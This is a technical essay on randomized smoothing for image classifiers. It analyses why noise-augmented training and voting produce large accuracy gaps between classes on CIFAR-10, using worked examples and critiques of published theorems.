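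If an attacker can shift any input by up to 0.5, the best threshold is −0.08, the same as it would be without an attack if both centres were 0.5 closer to zero. On unperturbed inputs, this threshold lowers the compact class's error to 2.8% and raises the spread-out class's error to 14.9%. Average error hardly changes, but the gap between the classes grows from 7 to 12 percentage points.

Compactness helps a class in this theory but hurts it in the theory of shrinking regions, because this theory uses a flat boundary. A classifier with no restriction on its boundary would give the compact class only the interval from −6.3 to −0.3, because numbers below −6.3 are more likely to come from the spread-out class. In many dimensions this interval becomes a ball, which smoothing would shrink. So whether a class gains or loses depends on the shape of the region the network learns as well as on how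 compact the class's images are.

Other studies without smoothing find the same weak classes. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) evaluated 17 CIFAR-10 networks trained for robustness with various methods. They scored each class by how far the correct answer leads the runner-up in the network's output, counting wrong answers as zero. Cats had the lowest score in 13 networks and dogs in the other four, while automobiles had the highest in ten. Shah and colleagues take this as a sign that the differences come from the data, such as the visual similarity of cats and dogs, rather than from a particular training method.

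They also report that more robust networks have larger disparities, but this again depends on the measure. The difference between the best and worst class scores tends to grow with the average score. But the Gini coefficient of the class scores, which measures inequality relative to the average, is lower for the five networks with the highest average scores (0.11 to 0.14) than for the five with the lowest (0.19 to 0.33).

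*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found accuracy gaps between classes across datasets, network architectures and training procedures, and attributed them partly to classes that share similar features. Trying to reduce the gaps by giving some classes more weight in training lowered overall accuracy or robustness.

### A default answer for unfamiliar noise

The networks trained on clean images may be giving nearly every noisy image the same label. Similarity between classes would not explain this, although it would explain why a classifier confuses cats with dogs. Experiments comparing networks with people suggest a possible explanation.

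*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) compared how three networks trained on ordinary photographs and a group of people sorted noisy images into 16 categories. At a noise width of 0.6, two of the networks, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, classified practically every image as "bottle". That width is a standard deviation of about 0.35 if the noise ranges from −0.6 to 0.6. The most frequent label under strong noise usually differed between networks and between kinds of distortion, and it didn't simply match how common the categories were in the training data.

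A larger follow-up, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018), found the same preference for "bottle" in a newer network, ResNet-152. For images distorted with phase noise instead, the network's usual answers were "dog" or "bird". People spread their answers fairly evenly over the categories even when they could not recognize much.

The follow-up also trained new networks on distorted images. A network trained on uniform noise, which adds a random amount within fixed limits to each pixel, outperformed people on images with that noise. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than chance on uniform noise, even though the two kinds look much alike to people. So these failures came largely from unfamiliarity with a particular kind of noise, rather than from a lack of information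 in the images.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) offers a possible mechanism. As inputs became less like the training data, the networks' outputs moved towards a constant, often close to the best prediction a network could make without using its input. In CIFAR-10, all classes are equally common, so that prediction is a probability of 10% for each class. Small differences between the outputs would remain, however. If "frog" gets 11% on every noisy copy and each other class gets slightly less than 10%, "frog" wins every vote. This would also explain why the default answer varies between networks.

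### Which explanation fits which result?

The accuracy gap between classes could have three causes: some decision regions are so compact that smoothing removes them, some classes are harder to recognize, or the network has had too little training on noisy inputs. Each table from Mohapatra and colleagues can rule out one of these as the main cause.

Class difficulty can't explain accuracies of 98% and zero in networks trained only on clean images, because the unsmoothed network classified at least 78% of every class correctly. Noise at σ = 0.50 also leaves enough information to do far better than zero, since networks trained on noisy images classified 42% of the worst class correctly.

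Either compact regions or unfamiliar noise could explain the results in the table, and for these networks the two explanations overlap. At σ = 0.50, nearly all noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image are about 27.7 away from it. If a network assigns almost everything at that distance to one class, the other classes' regions do not extend that far, so those classes lose the vote and smoothing removes their regions. The regions stop short because the noise is unfamiliar to the network.

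The highest per-class accuracy drops from 100% at σ = 0.12 to 72% at σ = 0.25, then rises to 98% at σ = 0.50. This is easier to explain by unfamiliarity, because the default class may change with the noise level, just as it changed between distortions in the experiments with people. Mohapatra and colleagues' table does not name the classes, so it isn't enough to confirm this.

For networks trained on the smoothing noise, unfamiliarity is an unlikely main cause, because the votes come from the kind of input the networks trained on. The remaining explanations are difficulty and geometry. Difficulty fits the evidence well up to σ = 0.50, because the weakest class is the same as in unsmoothed networks and the odds ratio is about the same. The larger ratios at σ = 1.00 and above could mean that compact regions are disappearing, that strong noise makes cats and dogs particularly hard to tell apart,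 or that the vote is turning small disadvantages into near-total losses. As with the average radii, each row describes a different network, so the table can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

A better test would use one network trained on both clean images and images with a range of noise levels. For each class, it would measure accuracy on clean images, on single noisy copies and after the vote, and record the wrong labels. If cats are simply hard to recognize, their lower accuracy should already appear on single noisy copies, and most misclassified cats should be labelled as dogs. If the network has a default answer, images from many different classes should get the same wrong label. If the accuracy gap between classes widens sharply from single copies to the vote, that would show that voting itself harms some classes.

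## What does training on noisy images optimize, and why is that a different goal?

Training on noisy images optimizes the base classifier to label individual noisy copies correctly, but the smoothed classifier is right only when the correct class wins the vote across an image's noisy copies. A network can get better at labelling individual copies while the correct class loses votes it used to win, and those losses can all fall on one class.

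This matters because nearly everyone who uses smoothing trains this way.

### Two losses

Image classifiers usually learn by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. The loss is 0 if p = 1 and 0.69 if p = 0.5, and it grows without limit as p approaches 0.

With noise, someone can average in two places. Mohapatra and colleagues write out both versions. The loss that matches the smoothed classifier averages the network's predictions over the noise and then takes the logarithm:

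smoothed loss = E over images of [ −ln E over noise of p(x + ε) ]

Noise-augmented training takes the logarithm for each noisy copy and then averages:

training loss = E over images of [ E over noise of −ln p(x + ε) ]

By Jensen's inequality, the training loss is an upper bound on the smoothed loss for every network. The function −ln p is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph lies above the graph. The average of −ln p over several values of p is therefore at least as large as −ln of their average.

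Mohapatra and colleagues call the training loss on noisy images a lower bound on the smoothed loss and attribute the argument to Cohen and colleagues. The original derivation is correct, but it gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood, ln p, which training maximizes. Cross-entropy loss is the negative of the log-likelihood, so the same derivation gives an upper bound on the loss. Minimizing an upper bound limits how large the smoothed loss can be, while minimizing a lower bound would not limit it.

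The two losses are equal if the network gives the correct class the same probability on every noisy copy of an image. If that probability varies slightly, the losses differ by about its variance divided by twice its squared mean. For a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference is about 0.002. The difference is large when the network gives the correct class a probability near 1 on some copies and near 0 on others.

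Noise-augmented training normally draws one noisy copy of each image at a time. One copy is enough to estimate the training loss without bias, but not the smoothed loss, which depends on the probability averaged over the noise. Estimating the smoothed loss well takes many passes through the network for every image at every training step.

### A two-class example

Suppose Model 1 gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on 60% of an image's noisy copies and 0.01 on the other 40%. Model 2 gives it 0.45 on every copy. With two classes, the correct class gets a copy's vote if its probability is above 0.5.

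Model 1 wins the vote with 60%, which gives a certified radius of 0.25σ, while Model 2 loses every vote. But the training loss is 1.85 for Model 1 and 0.80 for Model 2, so training would favour Model 2 even though it gets the image wrong. The smoothed loss ranks them correctly, at 0.51 for Model 1 and 0.80 for Model 2.

Almost all of Model 1's training loss comes from the 40% of copies that it gets wrong, each of which has a loss of 4.6. If the correct class's probability on those copies fell from 0.01 to 0.001, the training loss would rise by another 0.92, but no votes would change. In the smoothed loss, these copies contribute only 0.004 to the average probability of 0.598, so lowering their probabilities further would barely change that average.

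However, Model 1's training loss is high partly because the model is overconfident. If it gave the correct class a probability of 0.6 where it now gives 0.99, and 0.4 where it now gives 0.01, every vote would stay the same, but its training loss would fall to 0.67, below Model 2's. Training can correct this overconfidence, so the example shows that the two losses can rank models differently, but not that a well-trained network would end up like Model 2.

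### Votes and averaged probabilities

The smoothed loss still differs somewhat from what a certificate depends on, because it averages the class probabilities, while Cohen and colleagues' procedures count hard votes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) treats both as one construction whose final step either keeps the probabilities or replaces the highest with 1 and the rest with 0.

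The hard vote and the soft average can disagree. Model 3 in the table, for example, is very confident in the correct class on 40% of the copies and slightly wrong on the others.

| Model | Probability of the correct class | Training loss | Smoothed loss | Average probability | Correct votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 on 60% of copies, 0.01 on 40% | 1.85 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 60% |
| 1, less confident | 0.60 on 60% of copies, 0.40 on 40% | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 60% |
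| 2 | 0.45 on all copies | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.99 on 40% of copies, 0.45 on 60% | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 40% |

Model 3 loses the hard vote even though it has the lowest training and smoothed losses and its average probability is well above one half.

Cohen and colleagues justify training on noise with an approximation that ignores this difference. They want to maximize the sum, over training images, of the logarithm of the correct class's vote share. But a vote changes abruptly from one class to another, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide training. They therefore replace the vote with the softmax, the smooth function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, and then apply Jensen's inequality. The Jensen step is a proven bound, but the softmax replacement is not.

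*MACER* (2020) describes a training method built around the certified radius. It shows that multiplying the scores by a growing factor before the softmax moves the probabilities towards 0 and 1, and that the soft certified radius then converges to the hard one at almost every input.

Even maximizing the logarithm of the vote share is a different goal from maximizing accuracy. Suppose one network gives the correct class 60% of the votes on each of two images, while another gives it 99% on one and 45% on the other. The negative logarithms add up to 1.02 for the first network, which gets both images right, and 0.81 for the second, which gets one wrong. The objective favours the lower sum, so if the two images belong to different classes, it favours the network with an accuracy gap between classes.

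These differences matter only where the loss is high. A network can misclassify a noisy copy only if it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, which means a loss of at least ln 2, or 0.69, on that copy. For any number of classes, the share of wrong votes on an image is therefore at most its average loss divided by 0.69. If the average loss is below 0.35, the correct class has a majority. If it is 0.1, the correct class has at least 85.6% of the votes, enough for a certified radius of 1.06σ.

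For images that the network handles well under noise, training on noisy copies leads to correct votes and certificates. Every image that the smoothed classifier gets wrong must have an average loss of at least 0.35. At σ = 1.00, these misclassified images include about 78% of the cats in Mohapatra and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test. A weak class has far more images than a strong one in this range of losses, where lowering the training loss may not help the vote.

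### The best possible classifier for noisy images

Better-calibrated probabilities would remove some of these conflicts, so it helps to ask what a perfectly trained network would do. Suppose there are two classes and unlimited training data, and consider one noisy input y. If a fraction q of the training examples that look exactly like y belong to class 1, and the network gives class 1 a probability of t, its expected loss at y is

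−q ln t − (1 − q) ln(1 − t)

This is smallest at t = q. The best classifier for noisy images therefore returns the true probability of each class given the noisy input.

To calculate q, let p_X(x) be the density of clean images, h(x) the probability that image x belongs to class 1, and φ(v) the density of the training noise, with standard deviation σ_t. The noisy input y could have come from any clean image x, if the noise happened to be y − x. The density of that combination is p_X(x)φ(y − x), and a fraction h(x) of it belongs to class 1. Adding up all the possible clean images gives

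q(y) = ∫ h(x) p_X(x) φ(y − x) dx / ∫ p_X(x) φ(y − x) dx

Each integral is a convolution, which blurs one function with another. The formula blurs the density of class 1, blurs the density of all images, and divides the first by the second. Common kinds of image count for more than rare ones, so if y lies halfway between a common kind of photograph and a rare kind, it probably started as the common kind.

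The smoothing noise level σ does not appear in the formula. The training objective also does not include the vote, even when σ_t equals σ.

Pal and Sulam derive a simpler formula, in which the best classifier's probability is h blurred with the noise. This leaves out the density of images, so it is right only if that density is flat over the range the noise covers, and for photographs it is very far from flat. The error comes from averaging h(y − v) over all noise values v, weighted by how likely each is in general. Noise is independent of the clean image but not of the noisy image y, so once y is known, the values of v that lead back to common images become more likely. This affects their theory of when noise-augmented training helps, which relies on interference distance, the distance between separate regions of the same class.

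*Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2019) gives an example of how much the density can matter. The data fill two discs of radius 1 in the plane, centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), and each disc is one class. The base classifier assigns the left disc to its own class and the rest of the plane to the other, so it makes no errors. But smoothing shrinks the region assigned to the left class, and with enough noise the smoothed classifier assigns the whole plane to the right class and gets half the points wrong.

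Głuch and Urbanke put the necessary noise at σ = 1.48, which is exact for an interval of length 2 in one dimension. A disc disappears at a lower noise level, σ = 0.85.

In this case, training on noisy points solves the problem at any noise level. The two blurred discs are mirror images, so the best classifier for noisy points divides the plane along the vertical line halfway between them. Smoothing doesn't move a straight boundary, so every point is still classified correctly. The formula without the density would blur the left disc's label with the empty space around it and wrongly predict that noise-augmented training also misclassifies the disc.

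Głuch and Urbanke suggest weighting the smoothing by the density of the data, so that votes from points where there is no data don't count. If the base classifier is correct on all the data, the result is the same as the best classifier for noisy inputs. A network trained well on noisy images therefore already does this weighted averaging. Smoothing then averages its answers a second time, without the weights, because the usual certificate applies only to an unweighted vote.

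Weighting by density does not fully solve this either. Głuch and Urbanke construct a problem in d dimensions where the base classifier's error is exponentially small in d, but the classifier produced by weighted smoothing misclassifies a constant fraction of the data.

### How perfect training can lose most of a class

Mohapatra and colleagues prove two theorems about a data set on which noise-augmented training produces a large class gap. One numerical example illustrates both.

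Each input is a single number. Half of all points lie at 0 and form the central class. The other half form the split class, with 80% of them at −a and 20% at 9a. Without training noise, the natural boundaries are halfway between neighbouring clusters, so the central class gets the interval from −0.5a to 4.5a.

When this classifier is smoothed with σ = 2a, each cluster keeps a majority of correct votes, so the smoothed classifier gets every point right. If the network is instead trained with σ_t = 2a, the formula for the best classifier gives the central class a wider interval, from −1.39a to 5.12a, which includes the cluster at −a. The table compares the two classifiers after smoothing with σ = 2a.

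| | Trained without noise | Trained with σ_t = 2a |
|---|---|---|
| Correct votes at 0 (50% of points) | 58.6% | 75.2% |
| Correct votes at −a (40% of points) | 60.2% | 42.3% |
| Correct votes at 9a (10% of points) | 98.8% | 97.4% |
| Accuracy on single noisy copies | 63.3% | 64.3% |
| Accuracy after the vote | 100% | 60% |

Noise-augmented training optimizes accuracy on single noisy copies, and no classifier can do better on that measure than the one in the last column. Its accuracy on these copies is about 17 points higher at 0 and about 18 points lower at −a, where there are fewer data, for a net gain of one point. But the correct class's share of the votes at −a falls from 60% to 42%, so the smoothed classifier misclassifies the whole cluster. The smoothed classifier's accuracy falls from 100% to 20% on the split class and stays at 100% on the central class.

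Minimizing the objective that Cohen and colleagues started from would have selected the better classifier here. That objective, the average negative logarithm of the correct vote share, is 0.471 for the classifier trained without noise and 0.489 for the one trained with it. Poor calibration does not cause the disagreement between the two training objectives this time, since the noise-trained classifier's probabilities are exactly right.

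### Why the larger cluster disappears

Very strong noise blurs the clusters in each class into one broad hump, so the classes differ mainly in their means. The central class has mean 0, and the split class has mean 0.8 × (−a) + 0.2 × 9a = a, on the opposite side of 0 from most of its points. A noisy input to the left of 0 is therefore closer to the central class's mean, so the best classifier assigns it to the central class.

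The exact ratio of the two class densities at x, after training noise, is

0.8 exp[−(2ax + a²)/(2σ_t²)] + 0.2 exp[(18ax − 81a²)/(2σ_t²)]

The classifier predicts the central class wherever this ratio is below 1. For a large σ_t, the ratio is about 1 + (ax − 8.5a²)/σ_t². As the noise grows, the right-hand boundary approaches 8.5a and the left-hand boundary moves left without limit. The small cluster at 9a stays just outside the central region, so the split class keeps its 20% however strong the noise becomes.

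At moderate noise levels, the left-hand boundary is close to −0.5a − 0.22σ_t²/a. It lies at −0.72a for σ_t = a, −1.39a for σ_t = 2a and −2.51a for σ_t = 3a, and it passes the cluster at −a when σ_t is about 1.5a. The boundary moves in proportion to σ_t², but smoothing spreads the votes only in proportion to σ, so the vote cannot restore the cluster's correct classification when σ = σ_t.

Theorem 1 generalizes this result. The split class has a fraction ε of all the data at ka and the rest of its points at −a, and each cluster may have some width. The central class's region grows in proportion to σ_t² if k > 1/(2ε) − 1. This condition holds exactly when the mean of the split class lies on the opposite side of 0 from its main cluster. In the example, ε = 0.1, so k must be above 4, and it is 9.

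The published statement is confusing because the classes are labeled differently in Theorem 1 and its proof. According to Theorem 1, the region of class 1, the split class, grows. The region that grows is actually that of the class at 0, which is labeled class 1 in the proof.

Theorem 2 treats clusters with no width and gives a specific noise level from which the main cluster is lost:

σ_t ≥ a √{ k(k + 1) / [2 ln(2ε(k + 1)) − 2k/(k + 2)] }

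It also requires k > e²/ε − 1, which is about 73 when ε = 0.1. The example has k = 9 and loses its main cluster anyway, so this condition is sufficient but far from necessary.

The class gap is then 1 − 2ε, not 1 − ε as Theorem 2 states. The surviving cluster contains a fraction ε of all the data, and the split class makes up half of it, so that class's accuracy is 2ε. In the example, the gap is 80 points, not 90. Mohapatra and colleagues' own extension to c classes agrees with this. It gives an overall accuracy of 1/c + ε, which for two classes is 60% here, and that is possible only if the split class scores 20%.

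### What the example says about real training

In this example, noise-augmented training does harm at noise levels between about 1.5a and 3a and some good above that, so the example does not show that people should train without noise. At σ = 3a, the smoothed classifier trained on clean points loses the central class, which gets 49.9% of the votes at 0. This is ordinary shrinkage, and overall accuracy falls to 50%. With σ_t = 3a, the smoothed classifier keeps the central class and the small cluster, and overall accuracy is 60%.

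Weaker training noise works better than either. If the network trains with σ_t = a and smoothing uses σ = 3a, the correct class gets 54% of the votes at 0, 57% at −a and 93% at 9a, so the smoothed classifier gets every point right. Training widens the central region just enough to offset the shrinkage. But minimizing the training loss on noise of level σ would never produce this classifier, because it is less accurate on single noisy copies than the one trained with σ_t = 3a.

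In *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) prove a related result for general models and noise distributions. Above a certain noise level, which depends on the training images, a model trained with noise can fit only some of the labellings that it could fit without noise. The clusters at −a, 0 and 9a are a simple example of a training set that a classifier can learn perfectly without noise but not with too much of it.

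Gao and colleagues analyse noise-augmented training as a proxy for smoothing, partly because its effect depends on the known training data, while smoothing's effect depends on the unknown distribution behind them. The three clusters show a limit of this approach, because at σ = 2a smoothing alone leaves every point correctly classified and the training noise causes the entire loss of accuracy.

It is less clear whether photographs behave like this. Mohapatra and colleagues scale their data set to a total length of 1 and say that the effect appears at σ ≈ 0.7, within the range used in practice. Their formula gives at most 0.54, and in the example, where a would be 0.1, the main cluster is lost once σ reaches about 0.15. But a data set of length 1 is a poor model of an image collection, because two CIFAR-10 images that differ by 0.1 in each of their 3,072 numbers are 5.5 apart, and σ is rarely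 above 1. Noise hides the difference between two groups of images only if σ is comparable to the distance between them, so the usual noise levels are too weak to merge groups that differ this much.

They could still hide finer differences. If two kinds of cat differ from dogs only in details that add up to a small distance between images, such as the shape of an ear, noise at σ = 1.00 may leave the network with little more than the average appearance of each class. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that perfect training on noise can produce a large class gap. They did not measure these distances, so they have not shown that this is why their networks misclassify cats.

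## Does noise-augmented training remove the gap?

Noise-augmented training narrows the class gap but does not remove it. Drawing more noisy copies of each image helps only a little further, and the smallest gap Mohapatra and colleagues reached on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.00 was still 45 percentage points. Four years later, Jin and colleagues measured noise-trained networks at σ = 0.50 and radius 0.12 and found certified accuracy of 59.4% overall and 36% on the worst class.

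### More noisy copies of each image

Mohapatra and colleagues suspected that using only one noisy copy of each image, as is usual, approximates the training loss poorly, which adds to the class gap. They averaged the loss over 10, 25 or 50 copies instead. The table gives the lowest and highest class-wise accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the gap in brackets.

| σ | 1 copy | 10 copies | 25 copies | 50 copies |
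|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67–94% (27) | 76–96% (20) | 78–96% (18) | 68–97% (29) |
| 0.25 | 55–90% (35) | 68–92% (24) | 65–93% (28) | 48–84% (36) |
| 0.50 | 46–84% (38) | 51–84% (33) | 52–81% (29) | 0–87% (87) |
| 1.00 | 22–73% (51) | 28–74% (46) | 27–72% (45) | 3–64% (61) |

With 10 or 25 copies, accuracy on the worst class rose by 5 to 13 points at every noise level, and the gap narrowed by 5 to 11 points. With 50 copies, the gap was wider than with one copy at every noise level, and at σ = 0.50 the smoothed classifier got every image of one class wrong.

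These figures don't include the spread over repeated runs. With one copy, the standard deviation of the worst class's accuracy was 4.8 points at σ = 0.25 and 0.50, but less than 2 points at σ = 0.12 and 1.00. A 5-point gain at σ = 0.50 could be due to chance. But the gains at σ = 0.12 and 1.00 are several times the usual variation, and all eight comparisons with one copy show a gain, so the modest benefit of 10 or 25 copies is probably real.

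Averaging over m noisy copies leaves the expected training loss unchanged and only lowers the variance of its estimate, so even with unlimited copies the network would still learn to label individual noisy images. Mohapatra and colleagues describe the extra copies as reducing the "estimation bias", but the estimate from one copy is already unbiased.

Fort, Brock and colleagues (2021), in *Drawing Multiple Augmentation Samples Per Image During Training Efficiently Decreases Test Error*, also tested training on several copies of each image, but with random flips and crops instead of noise. On CIFAR-100, with 64 different images in each training step, 16 copies per image gave 74.3% accuracy after 128 passes through the data. One copy gave 74.1% after 256 passes, and training without flips or crops gave 61.4%. Almost all the benefit of the flips and crops came from changing the average gradient,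 which is the direction in which training adjusts the network. The randomness they added to the gradient did slight harm. This fits the small gains from 10 or 25 noisy copies, although Fort and colleagues measured only overall accuracy.

### What can the collapse at 50 copies show?

Approximating the training loss more closely can't explain the collapse. If the number of different images per step stays the same, the part of the gradient's variance that comes from the noise is inversely proportional to the number of noisy copies of each image. With 25 copies it is 4% of what it is with one, and with 50 it is 2%. If minimizing the loss more exactly drove one class's accuracy to zero, that accuracy should have started to fall by 25 copies, but the worst class was slightly more accurate with 25 copies than with 10.

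A failure of the training process is more likely. Graphics memory limits how many inputs fit into one step, so people often keep the total number B fixed and include fewer different images. The variance of the gradient is then approximately

(m × V_image + V_noise) / B

where V_image is the variance between different images and V_noise is the variance between noisy copies of one image. Going from 25 to 50 copies doubles the first term. A step with 256 inputs would contain only about five different images, which can't include all ten classes. Fort and colleagues found that, at a fixed B, networks trained with many copies were slower to fit the training images, although their test accuracy usually still improved.

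Training on only a few different images per step can also disrupt batch normalization, a common technique that rescales each layer's values using their mean and spread over the current inputs. Five images give poor estimates of both. Fort and colleagues removed batch normalization from their networks because its effects depend strongly on which inputs these statistics are calculated from.

This explanation is a guess, since Mohapatra and colleagues don't say how they set the number of images per step or the length of training. Comparing the final training losses would test it. If the loss was higher with 50 copies than with 25, the network trained with 50 had not minimized the training objective.

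Mohapatra and colleagues take the collapse as a sign of "a more fundamental problem" with noise-augmented training. I think the results with 10 and 25 copies are better evidence for that, because training evidently worked in those cases, yet a gap of about 45 points remained at σ = 1.00. A mismatch between the training loss and the vote is one possible reason for the remaining gap. Another is that cats may be harder to recognize under heavy noise.

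### How much training noise is best?

The benefit to overall accuracy is much clearer. Gao and colleagues compared smoothed networks trained with and without noise on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. As σ increased, accuracy collapsed sooner in the networks trained without noise, usually just as smoothing began to give useful protection against attacks.

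In most experiments σ_t equals σ. Pal and Sulam varied the two separately between 0 and 1. They trained a network at each of many closely spaced values of σ_t and smoothed every network at several values of σ. They counted 100 votes per prediction on 10,000 MNIST test images and 200 per prediction on 4,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Some training noise was better than none at every smoothing level they report, but the best σ_t generally differed from σ.

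By contrast, Cohen and colleagues held σ at 0.50 and varied σ_t. They found that certified accuracy was highest when the two were equal, and that too little training noise was worse than too much.

The two results are compatible because they concern different measures. Pal and Sulam counted a test image as correct whether its class won 55% of the votes or 99%, but at σ = 0.50 those shares give certified radii of 0.06 and 1.16. A user who needs certificates therefore wants high vote shares, and training at σ_t = σ helps because it trains the network on images with the same noise level as those it classifies in the vote. Another σ_t may work better if the user only needs correct answers.

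Neither experiment breaks down accuracy by class, so it is unknown whether a different σ_t would narrow the class gap. In the example with three clusters of points, a σ_t of one third of σ removed the gap. Repeating Pal and Sulam's grid of σ_t and σ with accuracy recorded for each class would show whether something similar happens with photographs.

### When does training noise only do harm?

Pal and Sulam also have a theory of when noise-augmented training helps. It covers two classes, 0 and 1, and starts from a base classifier that makes as few errors as possible on clean inputs. The excess risk is the error rate after noise-augmented training and smoothing, minus this base classifier's error rate without noise. For a given σ, training noise helps if the excess risk is lower at some σ_t above zero than at σ_t = 0.

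Their answer depends on the interference distance between the separate regions of class 1. They use the smallest such distance to prove that noise harms and the largest to prove that it helps.

Theorem 4.1 describes the case where noise-augmented training is harmful. An input inside any of several balls belongs to class 1 with probability 0.5 + τ, where τ is between 0 and 0.5. Every input outside the balls belongs to class 0. The training and smoothing noise are uniform, so each has a maximum length, and the distance between balls is greater than either maximum.

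After training on noise, the classifier returns class 1 at a point only if

(0.5 + τ) × S ≥ 0.5

where S is the share of the noise around that point that lands in the ball. With perfectly reliable labels (τ = 0.5), S has to be at least one half, so the ball shrinks just as it would in a two-class vote. Less reliable labels make matters worse. If an input in the ball belongs to class 1 only 75% of the time, S has to be at least two thirds.

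The vote then shrinks the ball a second time. The other balls are too far away to contribute any noise, so nothing offsets the loss. The final error rate is

(0.5 + τ) × P(original balls) − 2τ × P(shrunken balls)

where P is the share of the data in the region named. Any training noise makes the shrunken balls smaller and raises the error, so the best σ_t is zero.

Pal and Sulam extend this to networks that learn imperfectly. If the learned probabilities are off by less than one half everywhere, and the balls are twice as far apart, both the highest and the lowest possible excess risk increase with training noise. This compares only the extremes, so a particular network could still do better with noise than without it.

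### A bound for regions of any shape

Theorem 4.2 gives an upper bound on the excess risk for regions of any shape. It places a ball inside each region, of radius ω, and reduces this radius by an allowance r for shrinkage. The excess risk is at most the share of the data that lies outside all the reduced balls:

excess risk ≤ 1 − Σ P(ball of radius ω − r)

If ω is less than r, that region adds nothing to the sum. With reliable labels, r is the median length of the training noise plus the median length of the smoothing noise. The bound is therefore lowest at σ_t = 0 and rises with σ_t.

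An upper bound can rise while the error itself falls, so this does not establish Pal and Sulam's reading that training noise brings no benefit unless the data have some special structure. They call the bound tight for the isolated balls of Theorem 4.1, but their proof establishes equality only when both noise levels are zero. For the ball of radius 1 in 50 dimensions, smoothed at σ = 0.1 without training noise, the bound allows the radius to shrink to 0.30, but it actually shrinks only to 0.71.

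The bound is uninformative for images. With σ_t = σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, r is about 27.7, but the largest ball that fits inside the cube of valid images has a radius of 0.5, so the theorem guarantees only that the excess risk is at most 100%.

### An example in which training noise helps

Pal and Sulam show with a one-dimensional example how nearby regions with the same label can reinforce each other under smoothing. The data are spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.25. Class 0 occupies the middle, from −0.02 to 0.02, and class 1 occupies the rest. The base classifier also assigns everything outside the range of the data to class 0. Smoothing adds noise drawn uniformly from −0.465 to 0.465.

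Without training noise, the decision region for class 1 has a total length of 0.46, and the smoothing noise covers a length of 0.93. Class 1 therefore gets at most 49.5% of the votes at any point, so the smoothed classifier never predicts it. Since 92% of the data belong to class 1, the smoothed classifier is wrong 92% of the time.

Now suppose the training noise is a random number between −0.05 and 0.05. In the middle of the gap, 60% of the noisy training points come from class 1, so the trained classifier assigns the gap to class 1. The class 1 region is now 0.50 long, and class 1 gets up to 54% of the votes and wins at every data point. The error rate drops from 92% to 8%.

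Noise-augmented training leaves the class gap at 100 points in this construction. Without training noise, the smoothed classifier gets all of class 0 right and none of class 1, and adding the noise reverses this. Overall accuracy improves only because class 0 is smaller than class 1. Theorem 4.3 extends the construction to more dimensions, but it is also about overall error, so it gives no reason to expect that noise-augmented training evens out accuracy across classes.

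Pal and Sulam then widen the gap between the two regions of class 1. Once the gap exceeds 0.05, the training noise can no longer fill it. According to their theory, class 1 is then once again not predicted anywhere, and noise-augmented training has no benefit.

This last step depends on their formula for the best classifier on noisy data, which leaves out how densely the data are packed. This matters at the edges of the range. A noisy training input at 0.28 can only have come from class 1, because there are no data beyond 0.25, so a well-trained classifier extends class 1 out to −0.30 and 0.30. If the gap is 0.06 wide, class 1 then has a total length of 0.54 and gets 58% of the votes at the centre. Training noise still cuts the error rate from 88% to 16%, although it doesn't fill the gap. The improvement comes from the empty space around the data, which is unrelated to the interference distance.

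In simulations closer to their theory, Pal and Sulam scattered discs of radius 10 over a square with sides of 100. When the discs were at least 3 apart, training noise did not help at any smoothing level they tried. When the discs could be closer together, training noise helped once the smoothing was strong enough.

They conjecture that photographs also have a small interference distance, because training noise always helped on MNIST and CIFAR-10. I don't find this convincing, because they did not measure the distance on either dataset and they note that nobody knows how to do so efficiently. A more ordinary explanation is that a network trained on clean images was never trained on the noisy inputs it classifies during smoothing. The theory leaves this out because it assumes that the base classifier handles the whole input space correctly.

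### Do compact classes expand or shrink?

Mohapatra and colleagues argue that noise-augmented training expands the regions of compact classes, which partly offsets the shrinkage from voting. In Pal and Sulam's theory, isolated regions shrink during training and again in the vote. Both accounts can be right because they make different assumptions about density.

Suppose class A fills a ball evenly, class B fills the space around it evenly, and A's data are k times as dense as B's. At a noisy input y, let S again be the share of the noise that lands in the ball. Among the training examples that look like y, the fraction that belong to A is

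kS / (kS + 1 − S)

A well-trained classifier returns A when the probability of A given the noisy input is above one half. This happens when S, the share of the noise that lands in the ball, is above 1/(k + 1), where k is the density of A divided by the density of B. With equal densities, S must be above one half, and the ball shrinks as Pal and Sulam describe. If A is 140 times as dense as B, it is enough for 1% of the noise to land in the ball.

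The table shows the result for a ball of radius 1 in 50 dimensions, with σ_t and σ both 0.1.

| Density of A relative to B | Radius after noise-augmented training | Radius after training and smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| 140 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 200,000 | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1.39 | 1.20 |

With equal densities, A's region almost disappears. At a density ratio of 140, training leaves the boundary in place, but the vote still shrinks the region. The effects of training and voting cancel out at a ratio of about 200,000. Above that, A's region is larger than it was originally and includes some of B's inputs.

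These ratios are less extreme than they look. If two balls in 50 dimensions contain the same number of points and one has a radius 10% smaller, it is 140 times as dense. A ratio of 200,000 requires a difference in radius of about a fifth. This supports the argument of Mohapatra and colleagues, who assume that the classes have equal numbers of images, so that a compact class is also dense. It also supports their warning that the expansion and the shrinkage do not cancel exactly. They say that at high noise levels the expansion can let a compact class dominate the others, as the central class did in the three-cluster example.

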